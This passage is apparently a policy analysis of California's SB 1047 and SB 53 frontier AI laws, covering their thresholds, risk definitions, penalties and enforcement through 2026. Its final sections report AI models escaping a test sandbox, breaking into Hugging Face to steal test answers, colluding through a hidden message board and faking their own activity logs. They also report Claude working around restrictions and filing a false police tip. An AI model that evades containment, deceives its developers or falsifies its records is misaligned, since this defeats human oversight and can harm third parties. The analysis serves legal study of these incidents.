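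These explanations are compatible. The definitions probably did not decide the veto by themselves, since most of the powerful opponents had objections that no redrafting would have removed. They probably mattered indirectly, because early ambiguity helped opponents recruit startups and open-source developers who would never have had duties under the bill, and the size threshold gave Newsom a respectable reason to reject a bill whose aims he endorsed. With a better threshold, he might have signed the bill or found another reason to veto it. He signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests he would not have vetoed every law on frontier AI, but that bill also required less.

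### Would a simpler demand have done better?

The bill's supporters had a simple message. Wiener told Lofgren that the bill would require developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to take "reasonable steps" to reduce any danger they found. McKinley told the Los Angeles Times that Meta, which opposed the bill, agreed with its goals and with the way Wiener described it, but remained worried about innovation, especially in open source.

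A better slogan would probably not have helped, because poll respondents mostly react to a short description, and that description was already popular. Turning it into law was difficult because "largest", "catastrophic" and "reasonable" each needed a definition, and companies reacted to those definitions.

A bill that required less might have fared better. Anthropic's July proposal was simpler, and if its liability clause had also been removed, no court would have had to decide whether a company's safety plan was good enough. Several opponents supported parts of such a bill. Lofgren and Eshoo liked the public reporting and the whistleblower protections. Ball said after the veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea and might pass if separated from the rest. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower rules, even in long letters.

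The strongest evidence for this view came a year later, when Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and cited the lessons of SB 1047. But SB 53 is simpler and weaker than SB 1047, so its success cannot show which difference mattered. A simple demand can also be strong. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended government licensing of advanced models, as Wiener reminded Lofgren. A licensing requirement is easier to explain than SB 1047, but there is no sign that the industry would have preferred it.

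A narrower bill would not have satisfied everyone either. OpenAI's argument against a patchwork of state laws also applies to a state reporting rule, though with less force because reporting costs less. And a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans would still have to define which companies it covered and which dangers the plans had to address.

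## How SB 53 defined its scope and the risks it covers

Newsom rejected model size as the test for regulation without proposing a replacement. After the veto, he commissioned a working group led by Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener rewrote SB 53, which had been mostly a whistleblower bill, to carry out the report's recommendations.

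### The working group's advice on thresholds

The group sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, according to what they measure:

- the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, such as training compute;
- the model itself, such as its score on a test of hacking ability;
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it.

The group advised that lawmakers should normally choose the kind of threshold that fits their purpose. They can use revenue or headcount if they want to spare startups, or test results if they are worried about misuse.

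To judge whether a threshold would work in practice, the group also asked when a developer can first know the result, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, it cited an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered and produced little visible compliance. Developers can estimate training compute before training, but outsiders can check it only if they can monitor the computers. Test results come much later, and experts have not agreed on which tests to trust.

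The group concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. It was also wary of thresholds based on company size. A small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, while a size test might bring in very large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Whatever threshold lawmakers chose, they needed a way to change both the number and what it measured.

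More than 60 people and organizations commented on the group's March draft. Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. For the time being, the Institute for Law & AI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. It also wanted definitions that are quick and easy to update.

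### How the numbers moved

The July 8 version of SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It had no dollar threshold, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) pointed out, whereas SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both counted the cost of training. Two rounds of amendments then narrowed the bill:

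| Version in 2025 | Who had the main duties | Deaths or serious injuries | Who could change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | More than 100 | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| July 16 committee amendments | The same, if annual revenue was over $100 million | More than 50 | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| September 5 | The same, if annual revenue was over $500 million, affiliates included | More than 50 | Only the Legislature |

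The alternative test of more than $1 billion in damage never changed. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the July hearing, explained the revenue test. It cited the working group's criticism of compute as a reason to add a second threshold, and took the $100 million figure from a proposal Anthropic had published that month. But revenue is a developer-level measure, and the working group had warned against those too.

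The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted that warning back to the Legislature. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a second hearing in September, they argued that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They added that the bill ignored some real dangers by leaving out small developers.

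Combining the tests addresses part of the working group's concern. A supermarket chain that tries out a chatbot has plenty of revenue but has not trained a frontier model, so the law does not cover it. The DeepSeek problem remains, because a small developer with a powerful model escapes the heavier duties. The September amendments kept lighter duties for smaller frontier developers, although the Chamber's letter described SB 53 as covering models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

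Chamber of Progress, a trade group, objected in July to SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The bill's July 8 text had no such threshold, and neither did the amendments, which used a revenue threshold instead. The objection would have applied to SB 1047, which did have a compute cost threshold.

### Frontier models and their developers

A copy of the enacted law in a database of AI policies, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how much of SB 1047's scope the drafters replaced:

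| Question | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of model? | Any AI model | General-purpose models only |
| How much training compute? | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Is there a cost test? | Yes, over $100 million | No |
| Does the developer's own later training count? | Probably | Yes |
| Does the size of the company matter? | No | Yes, for the heavier duties |
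| Is there a category for modified copies? | Yes, derivatives | No |

Under SB 53, a "frontier model" must be a foundation model, defined as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition excludes the San Diego weather-forecasting company's harmless model, which might have needed annual audits under SB 1047. It also excludes specialized biology models, however much computing power is used to train them. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialized models, but the law he signed excludes specialized models of any size.

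Because SB 53 has no cost test, developers don't have to average cloud prices or work out which chips to price. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model whether the computing cost $2.00 or $1.40 per GPU-hour. As computing gets cheaper, SB 53 will also cover more developers, whom SB 1047's cost floor would have exempted. The July 8 findings included a claim that the 10^26 threshold captured only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The enacted findings rightly omit it, since at Clark's chip speeds and a rental price of $1.40 per GPU-hour, reaching the threshold could already have cost as little as $49 million in 2024.

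The law also makes clear that post-training counts. A developer must add up the computing used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification it applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then updates it three times, using 10^25 each time, the second update brings the total to exactly 10^26, which is not enough, and the third makes the model a frontier model. The law does not mention synthetic data or the computing a model uses to answer questions, so those gaps remain.

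A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk.

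### A startup with investors but few customers

Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion, has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $139 million on a training run slightly over the 10^26 FLOP threshold. SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to publish its own assessments of catastrophic risk.

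Revenue is a poor measure here because it excludes the investors' $2 billion, which could pay for both the training and a compliance team. An investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the startup, and the law does not define control. The lighter duties could also last for some time after the startup succeeds. If its revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

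One advantage of the test is that a company knows its status at the start of each year, though outsiders may not, since private companies rarely publish their accounts.

### A rich company with a dangerous smaller model

A company with $50 billion in revenue that trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under SB 53 for that model, even if the model is good at helping novices make pathogens. The company's size makes no difference because the compute test comes first. SB 1047 would not have covered the model either.

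The July and September versions of SB 53 differ on whether a company that has trained a larger model must also account for its smaller ones. Under the July 8 text, a company that passed 10^26 FLOP even once became a large developer, and its safety protocol had to cover all its foundation models or explain why some posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the framework to frontier models. The July approach was better on this point, because a company that already has a safety team can assess one more model with little extra work, and startups would not have had to do anything.

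Distillation makes this case more likely, because a small model can learn much of what a larger teacher model can do. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's computing as well. The law counts computing used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but a student model with new weights is not obviously a modification of its teacher.

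### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

SB 1047's drafters rewrote its threshold for fine-tuners twice, but the final version still contained a drafting error. SB 53 avoids that error because it has no threshold for fine-tuners and no term for derivative models, but this leaves open how the law treats fine-tuners.

Curl reads SB 53 as counting all the computing that went into a model, no matter who paid for it. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a travel company spends about $10,000 to fine-tune a copy for customer service, using 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Under Curl's reading, the travel company would be a frontier developer, and a large one if its revenue is over $500 million. Curl gives Airbnb as a possible example because it makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has not disclosed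 how much computing it used, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could calculate the total.

I think the other reading is better, because the definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and the travel company has used almost none. Curl does not discuss those words. The Legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, while Curl's reading would require a transparency report from every hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned copy. But the text is not conclusive, because the computing total it refers to includes "the original training run" without specifying whose.

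If only a company's own computing counts, very large fine-tunes also fall outside the law. A company that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $56 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become a developer under SB 1047. Under this reading of SB 53, it would have no duties, even if it changed the model a great deal. Curl also worries about this result, because companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl would count all the computing but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

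The original developer keeps some responsibility for modified copies. Catastrophic risk includes risk from "deployment", and the law defines deploying a model as making it available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore explain in its framework how it addresses the risk that someone will remove the safeguards. The Chamber asked the Legislature to declare that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model, but the enacted definitions contain no such limit.

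### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

SB 1047's "critical harm" was a kind of disaster. SB 53's "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The drafters also changed which disasters count:

| Element | Critical harm, SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk, SB 53 |
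|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million, but not for weapons | More than $1 billion, in every category |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Creating or using one | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, but with no meaningful human oversight |
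| Other crimes by a model | Limited oversight; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | No separate category | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Other disasters | "Other grave harms" | None |

SB 53 makes several of the hard cases from 2024 easier. A radioactive device that makes a city center uninhabitable counts if it does more than $1 billion of damage, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway counts if it seriously injures more than 50 people. A model that, acting on its own, blacks out Chicago can count even if California is unaffected. Theft expressly includes theft by false pretense, so a court would not have to decide whether fraud by an AI agent is a type of crime the law covers.

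The agent that takes $3,000 from each of 200,000 people no longer qualifies, because the $600 million loss is below the new threshold. If it defrauded 400,000 people, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the agent might need months and hundreds of thousands of separate lies. The July 8 text covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which plainly included such a campaign. The Chamber called that phrase contradictory, and by September the drafters had cut it to "a single incident". A court could still treat one agent's campaign as one incident, but the company's lawyers would point to the words the Legislature removed.

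The change to the cyberattack clause matters more. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and write the code to exploit it. The gang directs the attack throughout, and 200 people die. SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model gave precise instructions, and SB 53's July text would have covered it because the model could "assist in a cyberattack". The Chamber objected that existing software can assist in one. The enacted law covers only attacks that the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight, so this attack falls outside the definition. It would probably qualify if the gang had given the model a target and left it to work alone.

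This limit is strange. In their September analysis, the committee's staff justified the definition partly by pointing out that a frontier model can write malware that once required a skilled computer scientist. That is a reason to cover the gang's attack, but the definition covers the attack only if the gang stops overseeing it.

SB 53 also made two changes that Anthropic had sought and the Legislature had refused in 2024. It dropped the catch-all from the definition of catastrophic risk. It also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, which addresses most of the company's concern about military use. Without the catch-all, the definition is more predictable, but a new type of disaster falls outside the law until the Legislature adds it, unless the model has escaped someone's control.

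Another amendment excluded losses in share value. If an AI agent's cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment and lowers the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts.

### Public information and other models

SB 1047's public-information exclusion could have excused developers of $200 million models for dangerous information that was also publicly available from a $90 million model. SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". If the $90 million model is general-purpose, it is a foundation model, so information available only from such models does not qualify for the exclusion.

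The exclusion also requires the information to be available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". It should not apply when a model assembles a weapons plan from fifty papers, because the facts are public but no one has published anything substantially similar to the plan. In 2024, that conclusion depended largely on a sponsor's explanation.

SB 53 leaves one gap from SB 1047 open. If someone posts an AI-written plan on a website, a developer could argue that the website is a separate source. The state would reply that the plan still came from a foundation model, and the text supports either argument.

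### Complaints about vagueness

The July 8 text separately defined "dangerous capability" as a list of things a model might be able to do, and used the term in its definition of catastrophic risk. The Chamber complained that these two terms and a third, "critical safety incident", overlapped and were confusing. In September the drafters merged the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, much as they had replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" in June 2024.

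In its letter, the Chamber also asked for exclusions for public data, nonmaterial contributions and "federation operation" (presumably federal operations). The drafters added these three exclusions but not those for blackmail, theft by deception or cyber threats, which were on the same list.

Chamber of Progress still called SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk vague and objected to "highly abstract risks" such as a model evading human control. The numerical thresholds are clearer than SB 1047's, but a developer still has to decide what makes a risk "material", which assistance is "expert-level" and how much human oversight is "meaningful". These terms matter less than "reasonable care" did in SB 1047 because they determine which risks a company must write about and don't help decide whether it may release a model.

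### The annual review

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the FLOP threshold by regulation. The July versions of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a broader power to redefine which developers were covered, and the committee's staff thought this could include tests of a model's capabilities. The Chamber objected to giving an official "unfettered" authority over the law's scope. The enacted law leaves the decision to the Legislature. According to its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology must review three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend any changes they need. The three are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

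In doing so, the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
- how simple the test is;
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three closely follow the working group's practical questions. They support keeping a compute threshold, since a developer cannot know a model's test results before training it. They weigh against Curl's proposal, because "a substantial AI development business" is neither simple nor easy for outsiders to verify. They also make it hard to count a teacher model's compute when another company trained the teacher and keeps the figure secret.

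The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026. Its first report is due in a few weeks and had not appeared by August, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature.

As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the Legislature must adopt any change to the definition of a frontier model. If it does nothing, the 2025 numbers stay in force. Some commentators have made the department's review sound more powerful than it is. Curl describes the department as able to update the definition, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, presents the law as "designed to evolve".

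The review also mainly favors raising the threshold, because the law requires the department to keep "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier. If leading developers move to 10^27 FLOP, the department would have a reason to raise the threshold and drop the models below it, whether or not those models are safe. The July drafts required the Attorney General to propose legislation if less wealthy developers, or developers behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted law removes that duty. It keeps a finding, already in the July text, that such developers' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but it does not require anyone to monitor for this. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no duty to reconsider the cyberattack clause.

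### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered some distilled models, which neither California bill clearly did. The Assembly committee's staff noted that the bill had no built-in way to revise its definitions.

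Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The March 2026 amendments replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and, as Maldonado noted, removed distilled models from the act's scope. A developer that operates in both states therefore has fewer differences to reconcile, but New York's act no longer addresses one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold.

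A federal definition could affect California's definition more than New York's has. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the department has no such statute to follow in its first report.

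## What SB 53 requires and where it is unclear

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write and publish its own safety standard and then follow it. The state can penalize a company that breaks its commitments or misdescribes them. It has little power over a company whose commitments are too weak, because the law doesn't set a standard for how safe a frontier model has to be.

A large developer has to:

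- write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
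- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

It must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover an outside tester who finds a problem.

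### A standard that each company writes

The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. They include the test results that would show a dangerous capability, the safeguards the company would then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Companies only have to explain "whether and how" they address catastrophic risks.

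Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and in tests each model makes novices 15 percent more likely to complete the steps needed to produce a pathogen. The first company's framework rules out release if the increase is above 10 percent. The second company's framework requires senior managers to review the results and decide what to do. If both companies release their models, only the first has broken the law, provided the second company's managers held the review.

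SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a statement of good intentions alone would not qualify. But the law does not specify how strict the protocols have to be.

### What SB 1047 had and SB 53 lacks

| Subject | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | The company's own framework |
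| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed unless the framework rules it out |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the model's computing cost | $1 million |
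| Court orders against developers | Available before any harm | Not among the law's remedies for safety violations |

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The drafters removed that requirement in September, even though Newsom's working group had emphasized independent evaluation. The Legislature wrote in the bill's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create a legal duty.

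### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The July version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, and the number could matter more than the cap on the penalty for each one. If a company leaves a required safeguard out of a model for 90 days, a court could count one violation, one for each day, or one for each version the company released.

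SB 53's penalty section names only large frontier developers. Smaller developers also have to avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if they break this or any of their other duties. The Attorney General might still be able to act under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that violate other laws.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included Anthropic, the University of California, the state's labor federation and many AI safety and children's groups.

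In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic argued that SB 53 wrote into law what leading companies already did. It warned that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The disclosure approach is close to Anthropic's own 2024 proposal, but without the liability after a catastrophe.

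The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. These three groups called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. A right to correct violations makes sense for a missing web page, but much less for a model released without a promised safeguard. The three groups also worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries, and that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this last concern by letting a developer amend its report later.

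OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company warned Newsom about compliance costs, saying that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". That is a reason to exempt small companies, which SB 53 does for most of its duties.

### "Substantially modified"

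SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, so each company again sets its own rule. Smaller frontier developers are not required to have a framework, which leaves them without a definition.

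SB 53 seems to allow a company to decide whether an update is substantial enough to need a new report by comparing it with either the previous version or the last version it reported on. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every two weeks, and each update raises the score on a test of virology skills by one point. No update looks substantial compared with the version before it, but after 20 updates the score is 20 points higher. If the company compares each version with the last one it reported on, it will need a new report at some point.

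It is also unclear whether a model counts as substantially changed if its weights stay the same but the company gives it new tools or lets it compute for longer on each question. These changes can greatly affect what the model can do.

Models that a company uses only internally need no transparency report, because under SB 53 a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The framework and the confidential summaries cover internal models instead.

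### Statements made in good faith

SB 53 does not define "materially false or misleading". It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement can break the law. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than the perjury clause in the early drafts of SB 1047, which covered only knowing falsehoods.

Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, although in three of the 50 trials its staff ran, the model corrected a serious mistake in a novice's plan. The executives may sincerely believe that three is too few to matter, but a court would still have to decide whether that belief was reasonable and whether the trials would matter to the public. The drafters removed the reasonable care standard from the rules on building and releasing models, but applying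 the rules on describing models still requires the same kind of judgment.

The exception applies only to statements. A company that breaks its framework because of an honest misreading has still failed to comply, though a court might consider the violation less severe. OpenAI's first dispute under SB 53 raised this problem five weeks after the law took effect.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report, treated the model as OpenAI's first with "High" cybersecurity capability. "High" is a category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets risk levels and the safeguards for each.

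According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that a High rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The group also claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

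Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, and that it could not prove the model lacked autonomy.

The system card gives some support to both sides. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI's own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government agency found the model still making progress after tens of hours.

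OpenAI also treated uncertainty more cautiously for cybersecurity than for autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on the lack of evidence so far that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

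A court would first have to decide what the framework required. In contract cases, judges often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project. But a framework is not a contract, and courts are reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, which could apply to OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI would have a better defense on that point, because the good-faith exception would apply if its reading of the framework was reasonable.

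The note might have counted as a change to the framework. If it only clarified what the framework already meant, the law required nothing more. If it removed a safeguard, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, so a company could weaken its framework, release a model the same day and explain the change up to 30 days later.

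The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, no public ruling or penalty had followed.

### The Hugging Face breach

A more serious incident in July tested the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
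- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, a company whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft unless someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm. The law's whistleblower section has a separate definition that also covers weight theft that damages property, but that definition only helps determine which employees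 the law protects.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could test how well they could hack. It confined them to an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to look for the answers to the test.

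OpenAI disclosed all this voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Nobody reported any deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through it step by step and conclude that each condition is uncertain:

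| Condition | For requiring a report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | The test was for hacking in a closed environment | It happened during a test of offensive skills, with the filters off |
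| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without instructions | Nobody was hurt, and a mass disaster was still remote |

KQED reads the second condition differently, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing something else.

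The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board, around 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is hard to describe as anything but deceiving the people who read them.

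Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, risk, the hardest to meet. The state could argue that the incident only has to demonstrate greater risk, however little damage it did. The models had conducted a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. OpenAI could answer that stealing test answers does not show that a model might foreseeably kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Both positions are reasonable because the law gives no way to measure the increase in risk.

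Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill could cover a model acting on its own without a user's request, whether or not it deceived anyone. But the relevant clause also required a demonstrable increase in risk, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

These legal tests are difficult for such a short report, which has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, yet the law requires a report only if those things are already true. They would require companies to report loss of control and model theft even when nobody is harmed. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so they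 now have the same problem.

### Claude and the police tip line

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a series of smaller incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

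No injury was reported, so the clauses on weight theft, loss of control and catastrophic harm don't apply. The false tip doesn't fit the deception clause well, because Claude misled the police and the clause requires deceiving the developer. Cases where Claude got around one of Anthropic's restrictions come closer. If it disguised what it was doing, that could count as a deceptive technique. But filling in a web form does little to show that a model could cause a catastrophe, so the risk condition would probably not be met.

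All four clauses apply only to frontier models, and Haiku 4.5 may not be one, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. If it took 10^26 FLOP or less to train, nothing it did could be a critical safety incident. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it.

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". SB 53's 15-day deadline would not have addressed slow detection, because the period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

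### The first year of enforcement

The public knows little about compliance. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The state prepared to enforce its AI laws. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability program. The xAI case concerned sexualized images, which are unrelated to SB 53. In August Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September, his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. Cheng's *Rob Bonta: We're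 Looking Very Closely at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

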